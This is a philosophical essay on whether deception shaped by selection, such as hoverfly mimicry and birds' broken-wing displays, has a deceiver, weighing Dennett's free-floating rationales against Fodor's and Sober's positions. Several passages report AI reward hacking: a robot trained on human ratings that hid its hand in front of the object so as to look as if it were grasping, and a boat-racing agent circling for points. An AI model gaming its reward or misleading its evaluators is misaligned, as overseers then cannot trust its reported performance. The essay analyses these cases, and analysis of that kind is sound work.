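# Free-floating rationales: whether deception belongs to the process that selected it or to the thing that misleads

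## Deception that nobody planned: the cases and the question

Hoverflies have no sting, but many species have the yellow and black bands of a wasp. Birds can eat these flies safely, yet birds that have encountered wasps tend to leave the flies alone. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after the nineteenth-century naturalist Henry Walter Bates. An edible species, the mimic, gains protection because predators treat it as a defended species, the model. The predator is the target, a term used here for any animal or person that a likeness or an act misleads.

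OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports a similar case in machine learning. Researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people judge clips of its attempts. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

In both cases, the trait or behaviour exists because it misleads. If birds did not respond to wasp-like bands, mimicry would not explain the fly's colouring, and if the people watching the robot had seen the gap between its hand and the object, they would not have rated its posture highly. Yet nothing shows that the fly or the robot aimed to mislead anyone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that designs like the fly's still exist for reasons, which no agent needs to have represented. He called these reasons free-floating rationales. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons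 exist, and about whether a deception explained by one has a deceiver.

### How birds shape a fly

Natural selection works on differences that offspring inherit. Suppose the hoverflies in a meadow vary a little in how yellow they are, and birds that have had bad experiences with wasps hesitate longest before attacking the yellowest. Those flies live longer and leave more young, which inherit the colour. After many generations the whole population looks more like wasps, although no fly tried to and nothing planned the change.

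A mimic's stripes protect it only from birds that have learned from wasps what to expect. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* (Chittka and Osorio, 2007) recounts experiments that the zoologist Mostler published in 1935. Laboratory-reared birds with no experience of stinging insects eagerly attacked bumblebees, honeybees, wasps and their mimics. The birds soon learned to reject them, and after an encounter with a wasp they also avoided rather crude mimics.

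*Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* (Taylor, Watson and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely a fly must resemble a wasp for birds to avoid it. The researchers scanned flies and wasps, computed the forms in between, and printed them all in coloured plastic. They fixed the models to the lids of small dishes in a wood in Cambridge, where wild great tits fed. At first they put a mealworm under every plain fly and nothing under the wasps. On the first day the birds showed no preference, and flies made up 47% of the first fifteen dishes they opened at each feeder. After three weeks, flies made up 88%. The researchers then added the intermediate forms, all with mealworms beneath them. Within about ten days the birds were leaving the true wasp pattern until last, and they avoided forms that were three-quarters wasp more than forms that were half wasp or less.

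The great tits could therefore tell even the best mimics from the model, yet the better mimics still fared better. This complicates the word "misled" a little, because a bird that passes over a doubtful fly may be acting cautiously without being convinced that the fly is a wasp. Either way, the fly's looks have made the bird's judgement less accurate, and the fly benefits.

Which features protect a mimic depends on the predator. In a laboratory test with newly hatched chicks, Taylor and colleagues varied colour, size, shape and pattern separately, and found that a wasp-like colour did most to delay an attack. There was some evidence for an effect of size, and shape and pattern had weaker effects. The delays were short, with a median time to attack of 1.28 seconds for a full wasp and 0.86 for a full fly, but such a difference could let a live insect escape. Against praying mantises, a half-wasp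 was as well protected as a full one, so a fly that people consider a poor mimic may still be good enough. Against jumping spiders, only a three-quarter wasp was as well protected as a full one. *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry* (2024) notes that most birds see ultraviolet patterns that people cannot, which makes human opinion a poor guide to how well a mimic works.

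These experiments measured the selection pressure that predators put on a fly's appearance, not the evolution of a population. That pressure depends closely on what the predators can see and remember.

### How training shapes a policy

A robot has no offspring, but its behaviour can also result from a process that strengthens whatever has the right effects. In reinforcement learning, a system acts by trial and error and receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it did. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that might earn positive reward for bringing a mug nearer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The robot learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions from its inputs. Sometimes nobody can write a formula for the reward, and the score has to come from the ratings of a person or model, called the evaluator.

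The policy usually takes the form of a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting them. It estimates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's error, and then shifts all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it. Where the aim is more reward, the step goes uphill:

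θ_new = θ + η∇J(θ)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, J(θ) is its expected reward with those parameters, ∇J(θ) is the direction in which that reward rises fastest, and η is the step size. In practice the training program estimates this direction from trial runs. Actions that led to high reward become more likely, and over many thousands of steps a habit builds up.

The formula does not include the reason an action earned its reward. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of a system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over the same three markers as they reappeared, and it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. Its designers did not want this, but it misled nobody, since the points came straight from the game. The grasping robot is closer to the hoverfly than the boat is, because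 its reward depended on what a person saw.

### Four levels of animal deception

The psychologist Robert Mitchell distinguished four levels of animal deception in 1986, and *L'évolution et la fonction de la tromperie*, an article on the evolution of deception, has much the same list. At the first level, the animal's appearance misleads, as the hoverfly's does. At the second, a fixed behaviour misleads, such as an opossum's playing dead. At the third, the animal has at least partly learned the behaviour. In Mitchell's scheme, this level includes the parent mockingbird that feigns injury and draws a predator away from its young. The fourth requires the deceiver to recognise what another animal believes, as when a chimpanzee misleads its companions to keep them from finding food.

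The fourth level involves representation. A system represents something when it has an internal state that stands for that thing and uses that state to determine what it does. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, compares a thermostat with a table. A thermostat has a state that varies with the room's temperature, and it turns the heating on or off according to how that state compares with the setting. A table has four legs because four legs keep it steady, but it has no state that could change and make it behave differently. The thermostat can represent only temperatures. To represent another's belief, a system needs a state that stands for how things seem to that other party, and a hoverfly's stripes don't require such a state.

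### Two kinds of sensitivity

The four levels sort deception by what happens in the animal. They leave out the process that produced it, which is most of what is interesting about the fly and the robot. The target's state of mind can make a difference in two places.

Sensitivity in selection means that what the target perceives or believes affects which variants the process keeps or strengthens. The great tits provide this sensitivity when they open the plain-fly dishes first. Sensitivity in action means that the system, while acting, adjusts its behaviour to what its target perceives or believes. A liar who notices a raised eyebrow and adds a convincing detail has this second kind. Either kind can occur without the other, so there are four combinations.

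| | No sensitivity in action | Sensitivity in action |
|---|---|---|
| No sensitivity in selection | A fallen branch that a walker takes for a snake | A tenant's one-off lie to a debt collector at the door |
| Sensitivity in selection | A hoverfly that birds take for a wasp | A game-playing program, shaped by games in which opponents fell for its bluffs, that also tracks what its present opponent believes |

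The branch's shape comes from its wood and the weather, not from walkers' mistakes. Selection may well have shaped the human ability to lie, but the table sorts particular traits and acts, and the tenant's lie had not been reinforced by fooling an earlier caller. If the tenant had tried several excuses over the years and settled on the one that worked, that excuse would belong one cell lower. The game-playing program is adapted from Thormann's example of a hypothetical system that learns which moves will make an opponent believe something false and makes them when the false belief improves its chances of winning.

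A behaviour can be triggered by its target without being sensitive in action. An opossum plays dead when a predator threatens it, but if this is a fear response set off by the predator's presence, it runs the same way whether or not the predator notices or is taken in. In that case, the opossum belongs with the hoverfly. A chimpanzee named Yeroen is harder to classify. After a fight with a rival, Nikkie, left him with an injured hand, he limped only when Nikkie was around. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) takes this case from the primatologist Frans de Waal. If the limp depended on whether Nikkie could see it, it was sensitive in action, even if Yeroen had no thoughts about Nikkie's beliefs, but it was closer to the opossum's reflex if Nikkie's mere presence brought it on.

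As far as anyone has shown, the grasping robot belongs in the same category as the hoverfly. OpenAI's account describes the robot's posture and the false impression it gave, but reports no evidence that the policy tracked what the evaluator could see or what they believed.

### Who is the deceiver?

Two of the cells are clear. Nobody deceives the walker, and the tenant deceives the debt collector. The program that both learned from its opponents' mistakes and tracks their beliefs is at least a good candidate for a deceiver. With the hoverfly, the features we expect to find together in a deceiver are divided between two things. Natural selection, which has no mind and is spread over countless generations, responded to birds' perceptions. The bird faces only a fly, whose coat stays the same whatever the bird makes of it. People still use the vocabulary of deceit. Taylor and colleagues write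 of the deception of predators, and OpenAI of policies that "trick the evaluators". Is there a deceiver in such cases, and if so, who or what is it? More experiments with great tits will not settle this, because the disagreement is over how to describe what the birds and flies have done.

Philosophers have given four answers. In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), Dennett credits the rationale to the selection process, which he calls Mother Nature, but insists that nobody ever had it in mind. Jerry Fodor denied that there is any rationale. He argued that without a designer's mind, nothing settles which of two traits that occur together was selected for, a challenge that a reader took up in the London Review of Books letters headed *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (2007). Artiga and Paternotte hold that the misleading trait is itself deceptive, because misleading is its function,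 the effect that explains why it exists. The fourth answer follows the traditional definition of deception, on which nothing deceives without an aim of its own. Thormann defends a version of this for strategic deception, which requires a desire-like state directed at the target's believing something false.

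## Dennett's view: reasons that existed before anyone had them

Dennett's answer to the question of who deceives the bird rests on a general view of what it takes to have a belief, which he first set out in *Intentional Systems* (1971), well before he turned to nesting birds and moths. He defines an intentional system there as anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In philosophy, "intentional" refers to the way a belief or desire is about something, and covers much more than doing things on purpose. The definition also refers to the people who do the predicting, and much of the later dispute over free-floating rationales goes back to that.

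### Three ways to predict a thing

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance finds out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner is using a simple version of this strategy. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. People predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, usually without knowing or caring whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that assumption is no longer useful, and predicting what the clock will do requires physics again.

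The intentional stance skips the details of the design as well. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will pursue those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to assume the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Desires start from a short list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and the predictor adds whatever the agent believes is a means to these. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate as the behaviour requires.

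In Dennett's view, a false belief needs a special history to justify it, and that history consists mostly of true beliefs. A man wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it. A bird fooled by a hoverfly fits the same pattern. It has learned that the banded insects it tried were unpleasant, and it sees that this insect has bands. Both beliefs are true, and they lead to its mistake.

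Dennett applies the strategy to clams, thermostats, a chess computer that does not want to lose its rook, and apple trees, some varieties of which are more cautious than others about concluding that spring has arrived. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path. If people can trick lightning, the vocabulary of deceit applies too easily. Dennett's safeguard is to define a true believer as a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously", which is a matter of degree. The strategy yields one or two useful predictions about lightning, but an endless supply about a person, which nobody could in practice get any other way.

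This puts Dennett between two familiar views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, and a good enough look inside the person would settle whether they have it. On the other, having a belief is like having style, and whether someone has it depends on the observer's interests. Dennett holds that the strategy objectively works on some things and fails on others, but that only someone who adopts it can see the pattern it picks out. This view does not restrict the strategy to things with brains, and Dennett went on to apply it to natural selection.

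### The bird with the broken wing

*Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* offered the strategy to ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour. Some of them wanted to describe what animals know and want, which behaviourism had discouraged, without committing too early to a particular model of how an animal's brain processes information. The paper's worked example is the apparent communication of vervet monkeys, but it introduces the free-floating rationale with a different case.

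When a predator nears the nest, parents of many ground-nesting bird species, some of them only distantly related, flutter off as though a wing were broken, and the predator follows what looks like an easy meal away from the chicks. Ornithologists call this a distraction display, and it is natural to say that the bird deceives the predator. Dennett points out that, taken literally, this implies the bird has a sophisticated grasp of its situation. To show how sophisticated, he writes out what the bird would have to be thinking as a soliloquy, a device he borrows from the biologist Richard Dawkins.

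The imagined bird reasons that its chicks are helpless if the predator finds them, and that the predator soon will unless something distracts it. The predator's desire to eat an adult bird could distract it, but only if it thought it had a reasonable chance of a catch. It would think so if it had evidence that the bird could not fly, which the bird could provide by dragging a wing. To reason like this, the bird must know what the predator wants, what it now believes, and what would change its mind. This is the most demanding level of animal deception, which requires a deceiver to recognise what another animal believes.

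Dennett thinks it extremely unlikely that any bird is so clever. In his more realistic soliloquy, the bird sees a predator, feels a tremendous urge to do "that silly broken-wing dance", and wonders why. He adds that even this credits the bird with too much, since it probably does not wonder about its urges. He calls such deflating accounts killjoy interpretations. On the most deflating one, the display is a tropism, an automatic response like a plant's turning towards the light. Dennett supposes this only for the sake of argument. Field experiments can test the tropism account on plovers, which Ristau (1983) discussed in *Intentional plovers or just dumb birds?*, a commentary on Dennett's paper.

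If the killjoy is right, should we stop calling the display deceptive? Dennett's answer is "Yes and no." The individual bird loses credit for the rationale, but the display still evolved because it fools predators, whatever goes on in the bird's head. To understand why these birds dance on just these occasions, we have to pick out the dance's power to deceive from the many other facts about the species' ancestry, most of which nobody will ever know. So the reasoning in the soliloquy still explains the behaviour, even though no bird ever went through it.

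If neither the bird nor its ancestors recognised that a dragging wing would fool a fox, who did? Dennett answers "Mother Nature", and immediately adds, "That is to say: nobody." He writes that natural selection "chose" the design for a "reason", with both words in inverted commas. He describes a general procedure in which we first attribute a rationale to a creature's mind, then find the creature too stupid to have it. If the clever behaviour is no coincidence, we keep the rationale but attribute it not to the individual but to the evolving genotype, the inherited genetic make-up that selection alters from one generation to the next.

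The condition about coincidence matters because it excludes cases like a fallen branch that a walker takes for a snake. An ingenious observer could write a soliloquy for the branch, but walkers' mistakes had no part in giving it its shape, so there is no rationale to pass on. The bird's case differs because the predators' perceptions affected which parents raised their young. Dennett transfers to the genotype a record of selection's sensitivity to those perceptions, which is different from the sensitivity in action that the killjoy denies the bird.

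Dennett observes that we readily make the same transfer, from the animal to the process that selected it, when the deception is not a behaviour. Nobody thinks that individual moths worked out the advantages of eye spots on their wings. We are tempted to think that a bird has worked out the advantages of its deception because it does, at the right moment, what a clever creature would do.

The transfer also leaves open whether the bird has some simpler aim of its own, because an animal that doesn't know what its behaviour is for may still want something. *Nature's Mind* (2005), a blog post that defends Dennett's approach, uses the example of sex. Its biological function is reproduction, but people often want it for its own sake and plan intelligently to get it. A parent bird might similarly want the fox to follow it, and act on that want, without any notion that foxes have beliefs.

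### What the rationale predicts

Dennett looks to prediction for evidence that the rationale is more than a story we tell afterwards. He argues that saying the rationale is there means there is a domain in which it predicts things and therefore explains them. In his moth example, where bats but not birds hunt the moths, we do not expect the moths to have eye spots, because a rational deceiver would not use a visual trick on an animal that can barely see it. We predict this by taking the intentional stance towards Mother Nature, as if she wanted the moths to survive and knew how bats hunt.

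One can reach the same prediction without imagining an agent. If no predator sees the eye spots, they save no moths, so moths with eye spots leave no more offspring than moths without them, and may leave fewer if growing the spots takes resources. A critic could object that this makes rationales redundant, but Dennett's point in this passage is that reasoning about what a deceiver would want gives the right answer, and does so for a reason rather than by accident.

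Dennett's reasoning would also lead us to expect deceptions that work on echolocation, the sense bats hunt with, and the luna moth has one. *Clever Luna Moths Use Decoys to Fool Bats* (Zuckerman, 2016) reports the work of the biologists Jesse Barber and Akito Kawahara on this moth, whose wings end in long tails. As a bat closes in, the moving tails draw its attack off target. This is weaker support than a successful forecast, however, because a biologist would not have known from the rationale to look for tails.

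*Nature's Mind* uses a rationale to make a prediction about ants that carry their dead out of the nest. The ants respond to oleic acid, a chemical that decaying corpses release, and have no concept of death or hygiene. The post argues that if corpses had released some other chemical, we can be fairly confident that the ants would have evolved to respond to that one. A reader objected in the comments that the ants might have evolved a completely different solution, so Mother Nature's reasons are good for explaining behavior but not for predicting it. The reader has a point, because the rationale identifies only a problem, the danger of keeping corpses in a nest. Many solutions would work, and selection may never come across any of them.

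Dennett later conceded that selection only filters, in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), a reply to the commentators Ringen and Bennett. Selection will keep a suitable variant if one appears, but nothing guarantees that one will. Ringen had discussed snails whose parasites castrate them, and had said that the theory predicts the best available response to the parasite. Dennett answers that this response may not emerge. The parasites may then drive the snails to extinction and die out with them, or the two may carry on indefinitely in a half-stable balance. He says that all we have are "the rationales of hindsight".

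This fits poorly with the confident talk of prediction ten years earlier, but the eye-spot example holds up better than most because it predicts that moths will lack eye spots where there are no birds to fool. Selection can't be relied on to produce a useful trick, but it has nothing to favour in a trick with no audience. The prediction can still fail for uninteresting reasons, since moths might keep eye spots for a while after their ancestors left the birds behind, or use them in courtship. Rationales seem to be most useful for predicting which deceptions won't occur and which features of an existing deception should matter. The experiments with printed flies were of the second kind, because they tested which features of an existing mimicry kept predators away.

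### Reasons without a reasoner

Dennett developed his account of free-floating rationales in a later essay, *The Evolution of Reasons* (2014), which Benzon (2015) quotes and criticises in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*. The essay distinguishes two questions. "How come?" asks what process produced something, and the answer need not mention a purpose. "What for?" asks for the purpose. Hard rock and waves explain how a headland came to jut into the sea, but the headland has no purpose. A hoverfly's bands came about because birds ate more of the plainer flies, and the bands are for keeping birds away. Dennett holds that the lifeless world had causes but no reasons, and that evolution began with "how come" and arrived at "what for". On this view, reasons existed long before anyone could state them, and biologists discover these reasons rather than invent them.

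Some readers suspected him of conjuring up ghosts. He answered that free-floating rationales are no more ghostly than numbers or centres of gravity. There were nine planets, by his count, before anyone invented arithmetic, and asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists to calculate with them. The comparison with centres of gravity is worth pressing. Nobody could find one by cutting an object open, and the centre of gravity of a ring lies in empty space. Yet we are not free to put it where we like. For parts with masses mᵢ at positions rᵢ, in uniform gravity, it lies at

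R = Σmᵢrᵢ / Σmᵢ

and its position settles whether a leaning object will fall over.

Benzon is unpersuaded. On his account, the pattern of interaction among a parent bird, its nestlings, a predator and their surroundings exists in the world, but the rationale is a concept in the minds of the people who notice the pattern. Calling the rationale free-floating turns that concept into a thing. Much of this disagreement is about labels, since Dennett and Benzon agree about both the pattern and the bird's ignorance of it. But the formula does reveal a difference between centres of gravity and rationales. Two physicists who know the masses and positions must calculate the same centre of gravity. There is no formula for deriving the reason for a fly's bands from its ancestry, and two biologists who knew that ancestry in full could still disagree about whether the bands are for looking like a wasp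 or for deterring birds.

This would not trouble Dennett much, because he thinks interpretation is unavoidably somewhat loose. His stock example is a vending machine that rejects a coin. In the 1993 reply, he says that no deep fact settles whether the rejection was an error, and that the answer depends on the purposes of the people who use the machine. He adds that he knows of nothing in more complex systems that would change the principle. This will not reassure a critic who wants reasons to be as definite as centres of gravity.

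The other later idea is competence without comprehension. Dennett's *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) takes its title from MacKenzie, a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks MacKenzie described the theory correctly and was wrong only to be outraged. He compares the theory with a discovery by the mathematician Alan Turing. Computers were originally people, who knew what arithmetic was, and Turing showed that a machine could do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

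The same essay compares the food sieve of a caddis larva with a lobster trap. Both take food from water, and they have similar features for similar reasons. The makers of lobster traps have understood most of those reasons and explained them to one another, although Dennett allows that some features may have come from centuries of blind trial and error. The reasons for the sieve's features are not represented anywhere, either in the larva's brain or in the process of selection. This clarifies what it means to pass a rationale to the genotype, which the earlier paper left vague. The genes do not contain the rationale. A cuckoo chick gets more food by following a routine of pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, and neither the chick nor its genes need to represent why the routine works.

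Dennett argues that as an animal or machine becomes more competent, it becomes less persuasive to insist that it comprehends nothing. A living cell contains enormous numbers of proteins that work like tiny robots, and nobody doubts that the cell's abilities come from these lifeless parts. He sees no reason why comprehension should be the one ability that cannot be built up in this way. He also thinks there is no principled answer to how much a creature must know before we can say that it understands. On this view, the cuckoo chick and the human schemer lie on a continuum, with no definite point at which creatures become deceivers.

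### The lookup table and the puppet

A robot trained on human ratings looks like an ideal case for Dennett's analysis of the bird. The grasping robot that put its hand between the camera and the object did what a cunning robot would have done. Nobody has shown that it was cunning, but its posture was no coincidence, because the evaluators it fooled gave the ratings that reinforced it. Following Dennett, we would attribute the rationale to the training rather than to the robot, with the changing parameters corresponding to the evolving genotype. Dennett has himself likened natural selection to the law of effect, the principle that animals tend to repeat what has been rewarding. As with the bird, nobody had to recognise the rationale, which here is that a well-placed hand would fool the evaluator.

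A trained system may still deceive people even if all its cleverness came from its training, as a thought experiment helps to show. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by finding clever replies stored in advance in a giant lookup table. Nobody could build it, because 26 letters and a space give 27¹⁰⁰ possible strings of a hundred characters, or about 10¹⁴³, while the observable universe has something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. But we can still ask whether such a machine would believe anything it said. Dennett's principles suggest that it would, although it only looks things up. In *True Believers*, Dennett counts as a believer any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well, and the strategy would work about as well on this machine as on a person. The replies are clever because thinking went into them, all of it before the conversation started.

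The bird's dance is also a stored response. Selection designed it long before this fox arrived, and the bird performs it when a predator appears. If thinking done in advance does not rule out beliefs for the table, it is hard to see why it should rule out credit for the bird.

Dennett could reply that whoever compiled the table had a mind, and that nobody with a mind designed the dance. A trained policy would then be classed with the bird, because gradient descent involves no more understanding than natural selection. But this reply fits poorly with his 1993 argument that selection and human engineers differ only in degree. He remarked that some engineers are "doltish and habit-bound" and adopt whatever solution occurs to them. The reply also proves too much, because if the compiler's understanding is what counts, the beliefs would seem to be the compiler's and not the table's.

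A better way to distinguish the table from the bird is by the range of what each can do. The table has an apt reply to anything anyone types, so someone who treats it as a believer can predict an enormous amount. Someone who treats the bird as a schemer will predict things that do not happen. A schemer would save its energy if the predator were blind or facing the other way, and would try something else if the predator ignored the wing. A bird with only an urge would keep displaying. *True Believers* tests whether treating a system as a believer yields reliable and voluminous predictions, regardless of when the design work took place. A system that owed all its cleverness to training could therefore be a deceiver in its own right if training had given it a broad ability to fit its conduct to what its target believes, but if training had given it only one misleading behavior, the rationale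 would belong to the training.

Actual trained networks are also easier to credit with cleverness than the table is. A network has far fewer parameters than there are situations it may meet, so it cannot store an answer for each. Training gives it a way of getting from inputs to actions, which it has to apply to situations that never came up in training. To that extent, it does some of the work at the usual time, while it is acting. All its cleverness came from training in roughly the sense that a doctor's skill all came from medical school and the wards.

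A wide range of behavior is not enough to make something a believer, though. A puppet under remote control could behave as richly as any person, and an onlooker could predict it very well by treating it as a believer. Taken literally, the test would make the puppet a believer too. Yet if a human operator steers it, it is natural to say that the operator has the beliefs and tells the lies. This does not mean that a trained system's beliefs belong to its training, because the comparison fails once training has ended. A puppeteer follows events and chooses the next movement, whereas the training program shaped the rule by which the robot chooses its movements and then stopped. The robot would be a puppet if an operator told it, at each turn, which falsehood to pass on.

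The two examples are hard to keep separate. A puppeteer could write down what the puppet should do in every possible situation, load the list into it and go home. The puppet would then be a lookup table, making exactly the movements it would have made before. The beliefs were the puppeteer's while the puppeteer was at the controls, but now they may be the machine's. The line might sensibly be drawn there because the machine, and no longer the person, responds to events as they occur. Yet if the puppeteer wrote the list to swindle a particular visitor, it would be strange if leaving the building transferred responsibility for the swindle to the machine, since someone who posts a letter full of lies is still the liar when the visitor opens it.

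So where a person planned the deception in advance, there may be two deceivers, the planner and the machine. Natural selection and gradient descent never planned anything, so neither is a deceiver. If the trained system is versatile enough to count as a believer, then on Dennett's principles it is the only deceiver. If it is not, those principles imply that the deception has a rationale but no deceiver. Dennett thinks there is no line between these cases, but a robot with one known trick is far from a clear case of a believer and close to the bird.

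## The objection that selection has no reasons

Dennett denies that the parent bird understands its broken-wing display, and attributes the reason for the display to the process that selected it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought no such reason existed. In his view, a mindless process can produce fluttering birds and banded flies, but it cannot make it true that the bands serve one purpose rather than another.

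### Fodor's argument

Fodor's *Against Darwinism* (2008) begins with frogs that snap at flies. Suppose every small dark speck that drifts past a pond is a fly. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at dark specks will then make the same movements, eat the same food and leave the same number of young, so selection of one is selection of the other. But there can be selection for catching flies without selection for catching specks, so we have to choose between them to say what the snapping is for.

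Philosophers call expressions like "selection for" intensional, with an s. If we replace one description with another that fits exactly the same things, a true statement may become false. "Believes" behaves the same way, since someone can believe that Venus is the morning star without believing that it is the evening star. Fodor's argument starts from this feature of the phrase:

1. If two traits always occur together in a population, selection keeps or discards them together.
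2. Biologists nevertheless say that there was selection for one of the traits and not for the other.
3. Whether they are right depends on what would have happened if the traits had come apart, for instance if most of the specks had been lead pellets.
4. Only two things could settle that: the intentions of whoever did the selecting, or a law about which traits win.
5. Natural selection has no intentions, and there are probably no such laws.
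6. So natural selection cannot settle which of the two traits there was selection for.

Fodor illustrates the role of intentions with an imaginary Granny who breeds zinnias for market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, but Granny selects for price and not for roots, because she has price in mind. If buyers came to prefer plants with short roots, she would breed those instead. Natural selection has nothing in mind, and Fodor finds Mother Nature no more credible than a "Granny Gravity" who likes objects to fall at a certain rate.

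A law would do as well as a mind, because laws also cover cases that never arise. But Fodor doubts that any law determines which traits win, because so much depends on circumstances. Being green helps an animal hide only if its background is green, and good camouflage may also hide it from mates. Being big is no better in general than being small, and there are many creatures of both kinds.

Dennett and Fodor had already quarrelled over this in the London Review of Books, in letters excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007). They disagreed about spandrels, the spaces left over where arches meet a dome, which biologists use as an image for traits that arise as by-products. Dennett pointed out that spandrels exist only because arches do, and that there was selection for the arches. Fodor replied that this missed his question, because nature, unlike a building,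 has no architect who wanted the arches and got the spandrels along with them.

The same argument seems to apply to the hoverfly. In a meadow where all the wasps are yellow and black, the flies with yellow and black bands are also the flies that look like wasps and fool birds. If nothing settles whether there was selection for deceiving birds or only for being yellow and black, biologists can still report that banded flies survived and that birds took them for wasps. But they cannot give Dennett's rationale, which is that the flies have bands because birds make this mistake.

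### Sober's reply

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, thinks that causes can determine which trait was selected for, without appeal to minds. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, considers a population in which some organisms have hearts and others do not. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises, so if organisms with hearts do better, both traits spread. There was selection of both traits but selection for pumping only, because only pumping helped the organisms survive and reproduce. Sober's definition is that there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having it causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully.

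Hearts kept animals alive by pumping long before anyone thought of testing whether the pumping or the noise mattered. A mind is needed only to find out which trait was responsible. An experimenter could stop hearts from pumping but keep the noise, or do the reverse, and see how the animals fared. If two genes always occur together, a geneticist can disable each in turn.

Sober had earlier illustrated the distinction with a toy in which balls fall through discs with smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. They get there because they are small, and painting them red would make no difference. Fodor discusses a similar sieve in a note to *Against Darwinism*, where he accepts that the structure of the mechanism explains why it sorts pebbles by shape and not by colour. He denies that this helps Darwinians, because competition is essential to natural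 selection, and a sieve would work the same way on a single pebble.

Fodor seems not to have noticed how much he concedes here. If the structure of a sieve can determine which property mattered, without a mind or a law of selection, then the structure of a bird's eyes and memory can determine which features of a fly mattered to the bird. Competition between flies affects how common bands become, but not what the bird responded to.

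Fodor later complained that critics had misread him. In replies written for the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), he and his co-author, the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, call it preposterous to deny that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes an animal's success. They accept that scientists can often discover such facts. They object that the theory of natural selection cannot explain the difference, because selection can respond only to the correlation between a trait and success, which is the same for both traits. They agree that polar bears are white partly because white bears were harder to see against snow. But they call this natural history, an account of particular chains of causes, and deny that any general theory covers the bear's fur, the giraffe's neck and the spider's web.

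This objection leaves Dennett with most of what he needs, even if it damages evolutionary theory. A rationale for the hoverfly's bands requires one true causal account of hoverflies and birds, not a theory that also covers other species.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also complain that Sober's definition makes the theory empty. If "there was selection for bands" just means that bands caused reproductive success, then causing success cannot explain why there was selection for them, any more than being a bachelor explains why John is unmarried. Sober agrees that these are the same fact. But biologists want to explain why flies have bands today, and they do so by saying that bands helped earlier flies leave more young. That could have been false, because bands might have spread by chance or alongside some other useful trait.

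Mimicry is especially awkward for Fodor because the animals doing the selecting perceive and learn. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, treats breeding as a special case of natural selection. Human tastes determine which dogs reproduce, as predators' tastes may do for other animals. A bird is not a breeder in Granny's sense, because it has no plans for future flies, but Granny's plans matter less than they seem to. If she means to choose the most valuable zinnias but always picks the reddest, her zinnias will become redder. Birds' discriminations affect flies in the same way, and this sensitivity in selection is real even though no bird intends the result.

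### How finely causes can be told apart

Sober's reply shows that there can be a fact about what there was selection for, but not that this fact will be as precise as the words we use to describe it. In the hoverfly's case, some distinctions are easy to draw, but one is not.

Taylor and colleagues separated colour from shape with their printed models, and found that colour did more to delay the chicks' attacks. Being yellow and black is also separable from looking like a wasp, although the two always go together in the meadow. Mostler's inexperienced birds eagerly attacked wasps and their mimics alike, so the colours gave little protection until the birds had learned what wasps were like. If all wasps turned blue, young birds would presumably learn to avoid blue insects, and yellow bands would lose most of their value. So there was selection for looking like a wasp, and being yellow and black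 helped because that is how wasps look.

Deceiving a bird is harder to separate from merely deterring one. Suppose hoverflies grew stings tomorrow. Their bands would deter birds at least as well as before, but would no longer mislead them. The falsehood therefore adds nothing to the deterrent effect. If anything it weakens it, because a bird that eats a few banded flies may learn that banded insects can be food. Past flies benefited because birds treated them as wasps, which was a mistake only because the flies were harmless.

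There was selection for deceiving birds in the sense that flies without stings did better when birds treated them as though they had stings, but not in the sense that being wrong about a fly made a bird more likely to leave it alone. I think the first sense is more natural, since a harmless fly cannot get a wasp's protection from birds without misleading them, but the causal facts do not force us to adopt it. The grasping robot raises the same difficulty. A real grip would presumably have earned a good rating too, so the reward favoured looking successful, and the evaluator was misled because the robot had not grasped anything. With a robot, though, engineers can repeat the training in a way that separates looking successful from actually grasping the object.

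Dennett accepts this much looseness. Ruth Millikan, who also gives natural selection a central place in explaining the mind, says they differ on this point. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she explains that on Dennett's view we interpret natural design through the intentional stance, so we always have some freedom in saying what nature's purposes are. That freedom lets us describe the purpose as either "deceiving birds" or "being treated as a wasp", but not as "being yellow", because the experiments with birds count against that.

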